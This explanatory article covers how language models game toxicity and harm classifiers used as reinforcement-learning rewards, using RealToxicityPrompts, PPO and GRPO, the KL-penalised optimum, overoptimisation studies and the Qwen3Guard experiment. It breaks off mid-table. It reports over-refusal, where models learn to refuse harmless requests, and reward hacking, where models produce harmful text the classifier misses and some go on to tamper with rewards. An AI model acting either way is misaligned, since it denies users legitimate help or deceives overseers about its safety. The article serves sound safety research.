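# How language models game toxicity and harm classifiers used as reinforcement learning rewards

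## How does a toxicity or harm classifier become a training reward?

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, following probabilities it learned from a very large body of text. Much of that text comes from the web and some of it is abusive, so a model at this stage occasionally produces insults, slurs or worse. One way developers suppress such output is reinforcement learning, in which the model writes something, receives a score for it, and is adjusted so that high-scoring kinds of writing become more likely. This takes far more scores than people could supply by hand, so in safety training developers often get them from a classifier, a second model that estimates how toxic or harmful a text is.

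This arrangement is known to be vulnerable to reward hacking, or gaming, in which the score rises without the improvement it was meant to measure. A model can earn a good safety score by becoming safer, but also by refusing to answer, avoiding whole subjects, or writing harmful text that the classifier misses.

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained is called the policy because it sets the probability of each possible next token at every point in a text. The reference policy is a frozen copy of the model from before this training. The reward is the number a classifier returns for a text, and that classifier is called the reward classifier.

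### Perspective API and its errors

The usual reward classifier in early detoxification work was Perspective API, an online service that Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017 to combat online harassment. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable and would probably drive someone out of the conversation. The service also scores narrower attributes such as insults, threats and identity attacks, but nearly all the detoxification work used the toxicity score. Because the definition concerns manners and their effect on a conversation, it doesn't cover a courteous explanation of how to poison someone.

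*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) describes the version of Perspective API that early studies used, a convolutional neural network trained on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites. Its scores run from 0 to 1, and Jigsaw calibrated them so that 0.7 can be read as a 70% probability that the text is toxic. It performed well on comments, with an AUC of 0.97, which means that it scored a random toxic comment above a random non-toxic one 97% of the time. Jigsaw later moved to a single multilingual model that works on characters, which *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes.

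Any such classifier can make two kinds of error. A false negative is harmful text that scores as safe, and a false positive is harmless text that scores as toxic. In an example from AlgorithmWatch's *Automated moderation tool from Google*, Perspective assigned a 32% probability of toxicity to a harmless sentence in which a Black woman agrees with the previous comment, and 3% to the same sentence with a French man as the speaker. Gehman and colleagues trace errors of this kind partly to the classifiers' heavy reliance on single words, such as swearwords and slurs. An insult that contains no such word is presumably more likely to score as safe.

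A tool for reader comments may also work less well on machine-written text. *RealToxicityPrompts* compared Perspective's scores with hand judgments by three of the paper's researchers. The judgments agreed with Perspective on 88% of 100 web documents, but on 80% of 100 texts by GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The correlation with the score dropped from 0.83 to 0.65. The samples are small, but the drop is in the expected direction. *Characteristics of Harmful Text* (2022) later argued that Perspective was unlikely to give meaningful scores for generated language that differs much from its training comments in length, topic or style. All of this concerns models that had not yet been trained against the classifier.

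### From score to reward

The usual detoxification reward is one line long. For an output y,

reward(y) = 1 − Perspective(y)

so that a text with a toxicity score of 0.1 earns 0.9. Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, used this as their baseline, and Cao, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Sparse Rewards*, used it too.

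Each training step then starts with a prompt, such as the first half of a sentence about a quarrel between neighbours. The policy samples a continuation token by token, up to 48 tokens in the experiments of Wu and colleagues. Perspective scores the continuation, and a score of 0.7, for instance, gives a reward of 0.3. The update lowers the probability of the tokens the policy chose if the reward is below what was expected for this prompt, and raises it if the reward is above. In practice the procedure does this for a batch of prompts at once, then repeats the cycle with the slightly altered policy. Information about toxicity enters the loop only through the classifier, so a sneer that scores 0.05 gets a reward of 0.95, and the update makes similar sneers more likely.

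For most of this early work the update rule was proximal policy optimization, or PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, developed on simulated robots and Atari games. PPO alternates between sampling outputs and making several passes of adjustment over them. For each choice it computes an advantage, meaning how much better the outcome was than expected; with language models the expectation comes from a value model, an additional network that learns to predict the reward from a partial text. PPO multiplies the advantage by the ratio between the token's new and old probability, and it clips that ratio, typically to the range from 0.8 to 1.2, so that the policy gains nothing by moving further in one round. Clipping limits each round only, and many small moves can still add up to a long way. Developers therefore usually add a KL penalty,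 a cost of strength beta for moving the policy's output probabilities away from those of the reference policy. In the common form it subtracts from the reward at each token

beta × log(probability under the policy / probability under the reference policy).

A single reward for a whole text says little about which part of the text was at fault. Wu and colleagues addressed this by calling Perspective after every sentence and rewarding each sentence by the change it made: the score of the text before the sentence, minus the score with the sentence included. Suppose that a continuation has three sentences and that an empty text scores 0. After a harmless opening the score stands at 0.05, after an insult at 0.60, and after a bland closing sentence at 0.45. The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is that of the method:

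| Sentence | Score before | Score after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless opening | 0.00 | 0.05 | −0.05 |
| Insult | 0.05 | 0.60 | −0.55 |
| Bland closing | 0.60 | 0.45 | +0.15 |

The penalty now falls on the insult. The three rewards sum to −0.45, the negative of the final score, whereas the whole-text reward would be 1 − 0.45 = 0.55. The two totals differ only by the constant 1 (and any discounting of later rewards), so the sentence-level version changes where the credit goes but not the overall target. Any toxicity that Perspective fails to detect in the finished text goes unpenalized under both versions. The bland closing sentence also earns a positive reward here, although it only dilutes the insult, which is still in the text.

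Wu and colleagues tried both versions on GPT-2 large, and the sentence rewards gave lower toxicity scores and better fluency than the whole-text reward. For each test prompt, they sampled four continuations and took the highest toxicity score, then averaged these scores across prompts. The average was 0.192 before training, 0.130 with the whole-text reward and 0.081 with sentence rewards. Perplexity, a rough measure of fluency on which lower is better, rose from 9.58 to 11.75 with the whole-text reward but only to 9.77 with sentence rewards. Perspective supplied the scores in both training and testing, so the results show that the score fell, but not how much less toxic a human reader would have found the text.

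Li, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Token-level Feedback for Controllable Text Generation*, gave each token a reward equal to the shift it caused in the output of their own toxicity classifier. They warned that raw rewards can lead a model to "flatter the scoring pattern" of the classifier and lose diversity. To prevent this, they sorted the rewards into bands and added random noise within each band, so that the model could learn the coarse order of the rewards without fitting the classifier's exact scores.

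### RealToxicityPrompts and its two metrics

All three of these studies trained and tested on the RealToxicityPrompts dataset. To build it, Gehman and colleagues scored sentences from a corpus of English web pages with Perspective, took 25,000 from each quarter of the 0-to-1 score range, and cut every sentence in half. The first halves became the 100,000 prompts. About 22,000 of these score 0.5 or more and count as toxic. The rest are innocuous, but a model may still continue them with toxic text.

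For each prompt the model writes 25 continuations, of up to 20 tokens each in the original set-up. Two numbers summarise the result:

- Expected maximum toxicity is the highest Perspective score among the 25, averaged over all prompts. It describes how bad the worst case tends to be.
- Toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more. It describes how often the model produces something toxic at all.

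A prompt whose worst continuation scores 0.62 counts as 0.62 in the expected maximum and as 1 in the toxicity probability. On non-toxic prompts, GPT-2 had an expected maximum of 0.51 and a toxicity probability of 0.48, meaning that about half of these prompts led to at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts. On toxic prompts, the figures were 0.75 and 0.88. GPT-3, a far larger model, did about the same.

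Later work mostly followed this scheme. Cao and colleagues trained on 85,000 of the prompts and tested on 10,000 non-toxic ones. Li and colleagues also tested on 10,000 prompts, and in their comparison PPO lowered GPT-2's expected maximum toxicity from 0.527 to 0.288 and its toxicity probability from 0.520 to 0.130.

Comparing such figures across papers requires care, because a maximum grows with the number of continuations sampled. GPT-2 large starts at 0.192 in Wu and colleagues' table, with four continuations per prompt, and at 0.527 in Li and colleagues', with 25. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (2024), a multilingual successor, samples ten and also reports the average over all continuations, which does not grow with the number sampled.

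### Guard models and group comparison

By the time chat assistants came into wide use, developers were less worried about rudeness than about whether an assistant would explain how to make a weapon or encourage someone to harm themselves. Classifiers built for reader comments are poorly suited to detecting such responses, so developers turned to guard models. These classifiers, usually built on a language model, label a prompt or a response as safe or unsafe under a written harm policy. *Llama Guard* (2023) introduced an early one, a version of the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2 that sorts user prompts and model responses by a list of risk categories. *WildGuard* (2024) added a third task, recognising whether a response is a refusal, and warned that its model would sometimes let unsafe content through.

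The more recent Qwen3Guard comes from the team behind Alibaba's Qwen models. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), it was trained on more than 1.19 million labelled samples and covers 119 languages and dialects. It also has a middle label, "controversial", for content that some harm policies allow and others forbid. The team's tests of existing guard models on several public test sets support adding this label. WildGuard agreed well with the labels of one set but was far too strict by those of another. Whether a verdict counts as a false alarm therefore depends partly on whose policy one applies, which was less obvious when everyone used Perspective's definition.

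Turning a guard model into a reward is simple. In the simplest version the Qwen team tried, a response earns 1 if the guard labels both the model's reasoning and its final answer as safe, and 0 otherwise. Other developers use a general language model as the judge. In *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), Qwen3-32B rates responses to safety prompts on a five-point scale that combines safety and helpfulness. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) uses the judge's probability as the reward because a yes-or-no version of the same judge worked less well.

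The update rule has changed too. Many current safety runs use group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training on mathematics. GRPO drops PPO's value model, which is often as large as the policy and costly to train. To find out what reward one should expect for a prompt, it samples a whole group of responses to that prompt and takes their average:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

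If four responses to one prompt receive rewards of 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.3, the mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.25, so the advantages are roughly +1.2, +0.8, −0.8 and −1.2. The update makes the two higher-scoring responses more likely and the other two less likely. GRPO keeps PPO's clipping and puts the KL penalty directly into the training objective. Because the advantages depend on comparisons within the group, developers tend to sample many more responses per prompt than with PPO, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out; *DeepSeekMath* used 64.

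If a safety classifier gives every response in the group the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the policy learns nothing about safety from that prompt. This happens easily with a reward of 0 or 1. According to *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026), when every sampled response to a hard prompt is unsafe, only the KL penalty and a bonus for variety remain active, and together they can spread the policy's probability more evenly over the unsafe responses. The Qwen team, who used a related algorithm, sampled eight responses per prompt beforehand and removed prompts whose responses were all safe or all unsafe.

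The other consequence comes from dividing by the standard deviation. Rewards of 0.98, 0.97, 0.97 and 0.96 yield advantages of about +1.4, 0, 0 and −1.4. A difference of 0.01 in the classifier's output, which may be only noise, then affects the policy update as much as the difference between an insult and a civil reply. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a variant of GRPO that omits this division.

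### Three forms of gaming

*Multi-Reward Hacking* also restates a formal definition of the problem, due to Skalse and colleagues. Call the reward that training uses the proxy, and the quality that developers actually want the true reward. Write J(π) for the average proxy reward of a policy π and J\*(π) for its average true reward. The pair of rewards is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

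J(π) < J(π′) but J\*(π) > J\*(π′).

π′ scores higher than the other policy but is worse. The definition requires only that two such policies exist, whereas gaming occurs when training actually moves a model from the better policy towards π′. The model need not intend this, because the update rule makes whatever earned more reward more likely.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) shows how far this can go in a task outside safety, where the true reward is easy to check. A model was trained with GRPO, using an imperfect automatic answer checker as the reward. The share of test answers that the checker accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share of correct answers fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. All five repetitions showed the same pattern. The starting model already produced many wrong answers that the checker accepted, so training only had to make them more common.

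Safety has no such answer key. Developers want an assistant that does no harm, is useful, and can still discuss the subjects people ordinarily talk about. A reward classifier measures only the first of these, and imperfectly, so a model can game it in three ways.

A policy that produces harmless but useless output, such as refusing every request or answering with pleasantries, correctly gets an excellent safety score from the classifier. The Qwen team anticipated this when designing their rewards, and warned that a model that optimises for safety alone may learn to refuse all queries. Smaller losses of usefulness are common. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, all 15 saved versions of a Llama model trained on the safety reward alone lost to the original model on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares the quality of answers to general instructions. A better classifier would not prevent this, because the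 reward does not measure usefulness.

Harmful output passes only when the classifier mistakenly scores it as safe. The policy continues to produce abusive or dangerous text, but in wording or on topics where the classifier misses the harm. This is the most worrying form of gaming and the hardest to notice during training, because the reward curve looks exactly as it would if the model had improved.

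A policy learns to avoid legitimate subjects because of the classifier's false alarms. When the reward is 1 minus the Perspective score, AlgorithmWatch's sentence earns 0.68 if the speaker is a Black woman and 0.97 if the speaker is a French man. Neither version is toxic, but a policy that samples both will drift towards the second. Over many updates, it may write less about some groups, or in fewer of their dialects, without producing any single output that a reviewer would flag. The forms can overlap, as when a chatbot declines every question about a particular religion, which avoids a legitimate subject and is useless to the person asking.

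## Why does training against a classifier find its mistakes?

Training makes outputs that the classifier scores highly more common, including harmful ones it misses. The share of the trained policy's output that these missed harmful outputs make up depends on how common they were before training, how much reward they earn and how strong the KL penalty is. This share can be calculated exactly for an idealised run that reaches the best possible trade-off between reward and penalty.

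### The optimum under a KL penalty

Take a single prompt. Write π(y) for the probability that the policy gives to an output y, π₀(y) for the probability under the reference policy, and r(y) for the reward. Training with a KL penalty tries to maximise

F(π) = Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) log( π(y) / π₀(y) )

where both sums run over all possible outputs. The first sum is the average reward. The second is the KL divergence, which is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as they move apart.

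*Learning When to Think* (2026) derives the optimum with a Lagrange multiplier, a standard device for maximising under a constraint (here, that the probabilities sum to 1). Setting the derivative for each output to zero gives

r(y) − β log( π(y) / π₀(y) ) = c

with the same constant c for every output. This makes sense: if one output still earned more than another after its penalty, shifting some probability towards it would raise F. Solving for π(y) gives

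π(y) = π₀(y) exp( r(y)/β ) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(y) exp( r(y)/β ).

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Putting this solution back into the condition above shows that c equals β log Z, so

π(y) / π₀(y) = exp( (r(y) − β log Z) / β ).

An output becomes more common when its reward is above β log Z and rarer when its reward is below it. The same is true of a type of output whose members all earn the same reward. The formula is the same whether the classifier gave the reward correctly or by mistake.

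There is only one such optimum. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) shows this by rewriting F(π) as β log Z minus β times the KL divergence between π and the optimum. That divergence is zero only when π is the optimum, so every other policy has a lower F(π).

*Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026) traces this result to control theory of the 2000s and notes that research on language models largely rediscovered it. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) interprets it for language models, with offensive text as a running example. In this view, the reference policy is a prior belief about what to write, the reward is evidence, and the optimum is the belief updated on that evidence. A classifier that gives a sneer 0.95 therefore supplies false evidence, which counts as much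 as true evidence would.

Korbak and colleagues also explain why developers need the penalty. Without it, the optimal model puts all probability on the highest-scoring output, or on several if they tie, even when the reward is perfect.

### Four types of output

Suppose that the reference policy produces four types of output on harmful prompts. The numbers are invented. Harmful outputs that the classifier catches make up 60% of the total and earn a reward of 0.05. Harmful outputs that it misses make up 4% and earn 0.95. Harmless on-topic answers make up 30% and earn 0.80, because the topic alone makes the classifier rate them as slightly harmful. Refusals make up 6% and earn 0.99.

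With beta at 0.1, missed harm has a weight of 0.04 × exp(9.5), or about 534. Caught harm has a weight of about 1, on-topic answers 894 and refusals 1,196. The weights add up to a Z of about 2,625, and each type's share at the optimum is its weight divided by Z. The table gives these shares, along with those for two variations on the reward.

| | Reference policy | Missed harm earns 0.95 | Missed harm earns 0.75 | The 0.75 version, cut to 0 or 1 |
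|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caught harm | 60% | 0.04% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Missed harm | 4% | 20% | 3.3% | 10% |
| Harmless on-topic answers | 30% | 34% | 41% | 75% |
| Refusals | 6% | 46% | 55% | 15% |
| β log Z | | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.91 |

When harmful outputs that the classifier misses receive a reward of 0.95, they become five times as common. Most safety statistics would still look excellent. The average reward rises from 0.37 to 0.92, and total harm falls from 64% of outputs to 20%. But the remaining harm is nearly all of a kind the classifier can't detect.

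If missed harm gets a reward of 0.75 instead, that reward is just below β log Z, so its share of outputs shrinks slightly, to 3.3%. The classifier still scores it as fairly safe, but refusals and on-topic answers score higher, so training shifts probability toward them. Whether missed harm becomes more common therefore depends on how its score compares with the scores of the policy's other possible outputs.

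The last column applies a threshold of 0.5 to the rewards in the 0.75 version, so those above it become 1 and those below it become 0. Missed harm now earns as much as a refusal. Training removes caught harm and leaves the other three types in their original proportions. Missed harm was 4 of the 40 percentage points that passed, so it ends at 10%. A threshold can reduce missed harm instead. If missed harm had earned 0.95, the same threshold would have halved it, from 20% to 10%. In both cases, the threshold leaves far fewer refusals.

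*Jev-as-a-Reward* introduced the names "concentration" and "escape" for the two outcomes. In concentration, the amount of missed harm falls, but its share of the remaining harm rises because training removes caught harm faster. This happens in the 0.75 case, where missed harm falls from 4% to 3.3% of outputs but rises from 6% to 99% of all harm. In escape, the amount of missed harm rises, as it does in the other two cases. Telling the outcomes apart requires measuring the amount of missed harm, because it ends up as almost all of the remaining harm in all three cases. The paper's own runs mostly showed concentration when the reward was a probability, and escape on one model when the reward was 0 or 1.

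### What the formula leaves out

Real training seldom reaches the optimum. The main runs in *Jev-as-a-Reward* used a beta of 0.001 and stopped after 300 steps. In the invented example, the optimum under such a weak penalty would be almost all refusals, but 300 steps may not bring a model close to it. A run that stops early behaves more like one with a stronger penalty. The next table shows the optimum at several values of beta, with a reward of 0.95 for missed harm.

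| Beta | Caught harm | Missed harm | On-topic answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 7% | 43% | 10% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 12% | 57% | 21% |
| 0.1 | 0.04% | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 0.01 | 0% | 1% | 0% | 99% |

As the penalty weakens, missed harm first grows, then shrinks as refusals, which score slightly higher, replace it. On-topic answers also rise before they disappear. Whether a run shows concentration or escape can even depend on when it stops. In the version where missed harm scores 0.75, its share rises from 4% at the start to 6.8% when beta is 0.3, then falls to 3.3% when beta is 0.1.

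The formula also assumes that training considers every possible output, but a real policy learns only from outputs it happens to sample. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) trained a small Qwen model on mathematics problems with GRPO, using a language model judge's verdict as the only reward. They defined 14 patterns of worthless answers that some judges accept as correct. For each pattern, they multiplied how often the policy produced it before training by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 of the main runs where gaming occurred, the pattern with the highest product was the first to take hold. The judge's acceptance rate alone correctly predicted the first pattern in only 6 of those runs.

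A pattern needed a few hundred rewarded responses before it began to spread rapidly. In the main runs, no pattern did this if it started with fewer than about two accepted responses among the 256 in each training step. Later in some runs, a pattern that the judge accepted more often overtook the first one, provided the policy was still producing it. This roughly matches the formula, which predicts that a pattern must be common enough to collect rewards early on, and that once most outputs score well, only a pattern that scores better can still grow.

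Before training, the policy almost never wrote these patterns (19 times in 174,760 responses), so Lyu and colleagues first fine-tuned it on examples that contained them. Without this fine-tuning, no pattern became common within 300 training steps. Harmful answers that the classifier misses may be less rare at the start of training, because a policy that has learned from web text can write such answers in many ways, but this will vary with the model and the classifier.

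The formula's third simplification is to treat every output separately. A neural network's outputs share parameters, so an update that makes one reply less likely also affects similar replies. Penalising open abuse presumably suppresses some of the veiled abuse the classifier misses, which would make the outcome better than the formula predicts. Generalisation can also make the outcome worse. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* cites studies in which models that had learned to game one reward went on to tamper with rewards or misbehave more broadly.

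The optimum may also be a distribution that no real model can represent, as Korbak and colleagues point out. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains what follows when rewards are 0 or 1. In theory, the optimum keeps all the variety among outputs that pass, as in the last column of the first table. But a model can't easily assign zero probability to every failing output while preserving that variety, and it can easily learn to repeat a single output that passes. When beta is small, repeating a few outputs that reliably pass therefore scores better than an imperfect copy of the optimum, and training tends towards mode collapse, in which a model produces only a few near-identical outputs.

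### Overoptimisation of reward models

Before researchers used guard models as rewards, they had measured the gap between a learned reward and the quality it is meant to capture. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) describes the standard experiment. It studied reward models, which learn from human comparisons to predict which of two outputs people prefer. Asking people to judge outputs throughout training would have been expensive, so a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters stood in for them. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and Gao and colleagues used most of these labels to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a policy against a small reward model and scored its outputs with the gold model.

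The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the small model's score kept climbing. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

gold score = d (a − b log d)

where a and b are constants fitted to the runs. (The paper calls them alpha and beta, but they have nothing to do with the strength of the KL penalty.) The curve peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and is back at its starting level at about 2.7 times that distance. Beyond this point the policy is worse than before training, by the gold model's standard. Gao and colleagues also tried best-of-n sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged and simply picks the highest-scoring of n outputs. The gold score then followed d (a − b d), which likewise rises and falls.

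Larger reward models had a smaller b, so the gold score peaked later and higher. Training the reward model on more comparisons also helped. A larger policy gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same distance, so it didn't game the reward model more. This result rests on only two policy sizes.

The KL penalty did not improve the gold score at any given distance from the initial policy. It only stopped the policy from going as far, which Gao and colleagues compare to ending training early. They caution that this finding could depend on their training settings.

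Random errors can explain part of the gap between the gold score and the small model's score, since selecting for a high score also selects for errors that raise it. But ordinary, bell-shaped noise wouldn't make the gold score fall, because the true score would still rise along with the measured one. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to outputs that differ from anything in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep rewarding length far past the point where it helps. A fall doesn't strictly require this kind of change, though. In the invented example, the classifier never changes how it scores a type of output, yet useful answers still rise to 57% and then disappear.

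*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve also fits methods that learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) found that the best attainable gold score grew very slowly with the number of comparisons used to train the reward model, roughly as the square root of the logarithm of that number. This held for best-of-n and when the researchers applied the exponential formula directly to 8,192 sampled responses per prompt.

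*Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) describes the theoretical worst case. It argues that a KL penalty does not mitigate reward errors that are heavy-tailed, meaning that extremely large errors are too common. A safety classifier has some protection because its scores can't exceed 1. With rewards between 0 and 1 and a KL penalty of weight β, training can make an output at most exp(1/β) times as common as before, which is about 22,000 times at β = 0.1. At β = 0.001, the limit is too large to matter.

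### Do more accurate judges prevent gaming?

Gao and colleagues' results suggest that a better reward model allows more training before quality falls. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, tested a similar idea on language-model judges. Wang used GRPO to train small Qwen models on grade-school mathematics. The only reward came from a judge that received the problem and the proposed solution but not the correct answer. The experiments covered 12 combinations of policy and judge and used no KL penalty.

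Wang found that judges that were more accurate before training tended to be gamed less. Wang measured accuracy by the judge's AUC for separating correct from wrong answers, and gaming by how many more wrong answers the judge accepted late in training. The correlation between the two was −0.69, with a wide interval from −0.94 to −0.14.

Even so, the best judge accepted more wrong answers as training went on. It started with an AUC of 0.87 to 0.89 and accepted 16% to 22% of wrong answers, depending on the policy. Late in training it accepted 47% to 54%. The other judges came to accept 76% to 99%. No policy became detectably better at solving new problems. The wrong answers that the judges accepted were mostly fluent solutions with an ordinary mistake, such as a sum that didn't add up. They look more like the harmful text a safety classifier misses than like the worthless strings in Lyu and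 colleagues' experiment, although nobody has shown that safety classifiers would fail at the same rate.

Lyu and colleagues found a case where policies gamed the more accurate of two judges more often. That judge was a version of the other that its developers had fine-tuned to check answers. It was 97.9% accurate on the policy's own answers, against 93.3% for the original, but policies learned to game it in all three runs on hard problems, compared with one of three for the original. The fine-tuning had made it more likely to accept two of the worthless patterns. It accepted each on over 60% of problems, while the original accepted them on 13% and 37%.

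The results are compatible. Wang compared general-purpose models not trained as judges, and among those a more accurate judge probably has fewer weaknesses of every kind. Fine-tuning can raise a judge's average accuracy while creating a specific weakness, and a policy can raise its reward by exploiting that weakness alone.

Test accuracy also counts false alarms and missed harm equally, although they affect training differently. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) found that, for the same amount of error, a checker that accepts too much did more damage than one that rejects too much. A false alarm from a safety classifier makes a harmless output rarer, but when the classifier misses harm, it rewards the harmful output and the model learns to produce more like it.

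The more basic problem is that a fixed test set weights each error by how often it occurs in that set, and training changes how often the error occurs in the policy's outputs. In the invented example, the classifier labels 96% of the reference policy's outputs correctly at a threshold of 0.5. At the optimum with missed harm earning a reward of 0.95, the same classifier labels only 80% of outputs correctly, because the policy has moved towards the cases it gets wrong.

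The effect is larger when the policy has few good alternatives. Suppose that on some difficult prompts, 99.8% of the reference policy's outputs are harmful and caught by the classifier, 0.1% are harmful and missed, and 0.1% are refusals. With the same rewards and a beta of 0.1, missed harm makes up 38% of the optimal policy's outputs, even though the classifier is right about 99.9% of the reference policy's outputs. GRPO adds to the effect because a high-scoring response gets a larger advantage when the rest of its group scores badly. In Lyu and colleagues' runs, an accepted worthless answer got about 2.6 times as large an advantage on hard problems as on easy ones, and gaming occurred only on the hard ones.

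*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of automatic checkers for robot control, states that a checker used as a reward must not give wrong scores in any region of inputs that a search could reach. An ordinary test set can't show that a checker meets this requirement, because nobody searched for errors when collecting it. In the last example, a sample of 1,000 outputs would contain, on average, one instance of the harm that the classifier misses.

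How rare a mistake training can find depends on the run. At 256 responses per step, a policy facing only such prompts would produce that missed harm about once every four steps, well below the rate at which patterns took hold in Lyu and colleagues' experiment. A run of 300 steps might never learn to produce it regularly. A longer run could, as could one that started from a model more inclined to write that way.

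## What does a model learn when the reward pays only for safe-looking answers?

A harmful request has many harmless replies, unlike most mathematics problems, which have one correct answer, and a safety classifier scores nearly all of those replies highly. *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety* (Kim, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks how to make a Molotov cocktail. An apology, a remark that cocktails are sweet, or a blank reply would each earn a high safety reward.

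A refusal is probably the easiest safe-looking answer to learn. The same sentence fits every request, so a reward for refusing one prompt also makes refusals of other prompts more likely. A safe answer with some content, such as an account of the injuries petrol bombs cause, suits only one prompt. Most chat models also refuse some requests before this training starts, so they don't have to discover the behaviour by chance.

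Guard models are unlikely to give a refusal a low score. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts in WildGuard's training data are labelled "unharmful". Those labels are reasonable, since refusing a harmful request is usually right, but refusing a harmless request scores just as highly. *DACE* (2026) describes a training set-up that avoids this problem by instructing the judge to rate helpfulness instead when a prompt is harmless. Without a change like this, nothing in the reward discourages the model from refusing harmless requests, which is known as over-refusal.

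In their early runs, Kim and colleagues trained the model on harmful prompts alone. Their safety reward came from OpenAI's Moderation API, a classifier that scores text for categories such as harassment, hate and violence. A response received the full reward of 1 if every category scored below 0.1, so a bare apology could receive the same reward as a thoughtful answer. The reward soon levelled off and the responses became much shorter, whereas in mathematics better performance tends to go with longer outputs. The model also began to refuse harmless and ambiguous prompts. Kim and colleagues therefore added harmless prompts with a separate helpfulness reward.

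Kim and Kumar (2026) report in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* that reasoning before answering only partly reduces over-refusal. They suspect that the reasoning often serves as a "rubber stamp" for a decision the model has in effect already made. They gave four open models 1,000 harmful prompts and scored both the reasoning and the answer for harmfulness. The reasoning rarely explored a harmful line of thought, and when it did, the answer tended to be harmful too. This is indirect evidence at best, because over-refusal happens on harmless prompts and the test used only harmful ones.

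### Evasive assistants in 2022

The problem predates guard models. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early assistant from the AI company Anthropic. Its reward came from a preference model, which is a reward model trained on human comparisons. Earlier in the project, many of the trained policies gave the same exaggerated reply to every remotely sensitive question.

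Bai and colleagues thought that replying "I can't answer that" was probably enough to score very well on red-teaming prompts, which people write to provoke harmful output. A model only has to recognise harmful requests to do this, and they expected that to be easier to learn than being helpful. Training pushed the policy's harmlessness scores into the upper tail of the scores for replies that people had compared. The preference model had few examples to learn from in that region, which is where Gao and colleagues later located much of the damage from overoptimisation. Bai and colleagues expected an assistant like this to be very hard to red-team but not very helpful. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem.

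Later that year, *Constitutional AI* (2022), also from Anthropic, reported that the same assistant often refused to answer controversial questions, and that after one objectionable query it could keep giving evasive replies for the rest of the conversation. The paper attributes this to the crowdworkers, who had rewarded evasive responses to harmful inputs. If that is right, the preference model had correctly learned what people preferred when they compared replies to harmful requests. *Constitutional AI* aimed to train an assistant that still declines unethical requests but explains why.

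Reward models can also favor refusals before any policy trains against them. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* (2026) compared reward models trained on helpfulness data, harmlessness data, or both. The harmlessness-only models did best overall, but not on tasks where answering was better than refusing.

### The Qwen3Guard experiment

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* reports how a safety-only reward affects a recent chat model. The Qwen team trained Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter model that can answer directly (non-thinking mode) or write out its reasoning first (thinking mode). They used group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), which works much like GRPO but clips one probability ratio for the whole response instead of a separate ratio for each token.

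The team trained only on harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection of harmful and harmless requests, some plain and others disguised to get past a model's safeguards. After the team removed prompts that gave the algorithm nothing to compare, 13,700 samples remained for thinking mode and 6,700 for non-thinking mode.

They compared two rewards. The guard-only reward is the simple 1 or 0 for safety, and a verdict of "controversial" earns 0. The hybrid reward adds a preference model called WorldPM, which scores how helpful the response is. Call that score h. The hybrid reward is then

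- min(−10, h) if the reasoning or the answer is unsafe,
- min(−5, h) if the response is a refusal,
- h in all other cases.

Qwen3Guard classifies whether each response is safe and whether it is a refusal. The reward is at most −10 for an unsafe response and at most −5 for a refusal, however helpful WorldPM rates them.

To avoid testing the model with the classifier that had trained it, the team used Qwen3-235B, a much larger general model, as a judge, and WildGuard, which also counted refusals. Qwen3-235B is not entirely independent, since a version of it helped to label Qwen3Guard's training data. Arena-Hard measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to general requests over a comparison model's, and GPQA tests scientific knowledge. The results below are in per cent.

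| Mode and reward | Safe (Qwen3-235B) | Safe (WildGuard) | Refusals | Arena-Hard | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-thinking, before training | 47.5 | 64.7 | 12.9 | 9.5 | 41.7 |
| Non-thinking, guard-only | 99.7 | 100.0 | 96.6 | 8.5 | 42.0 |
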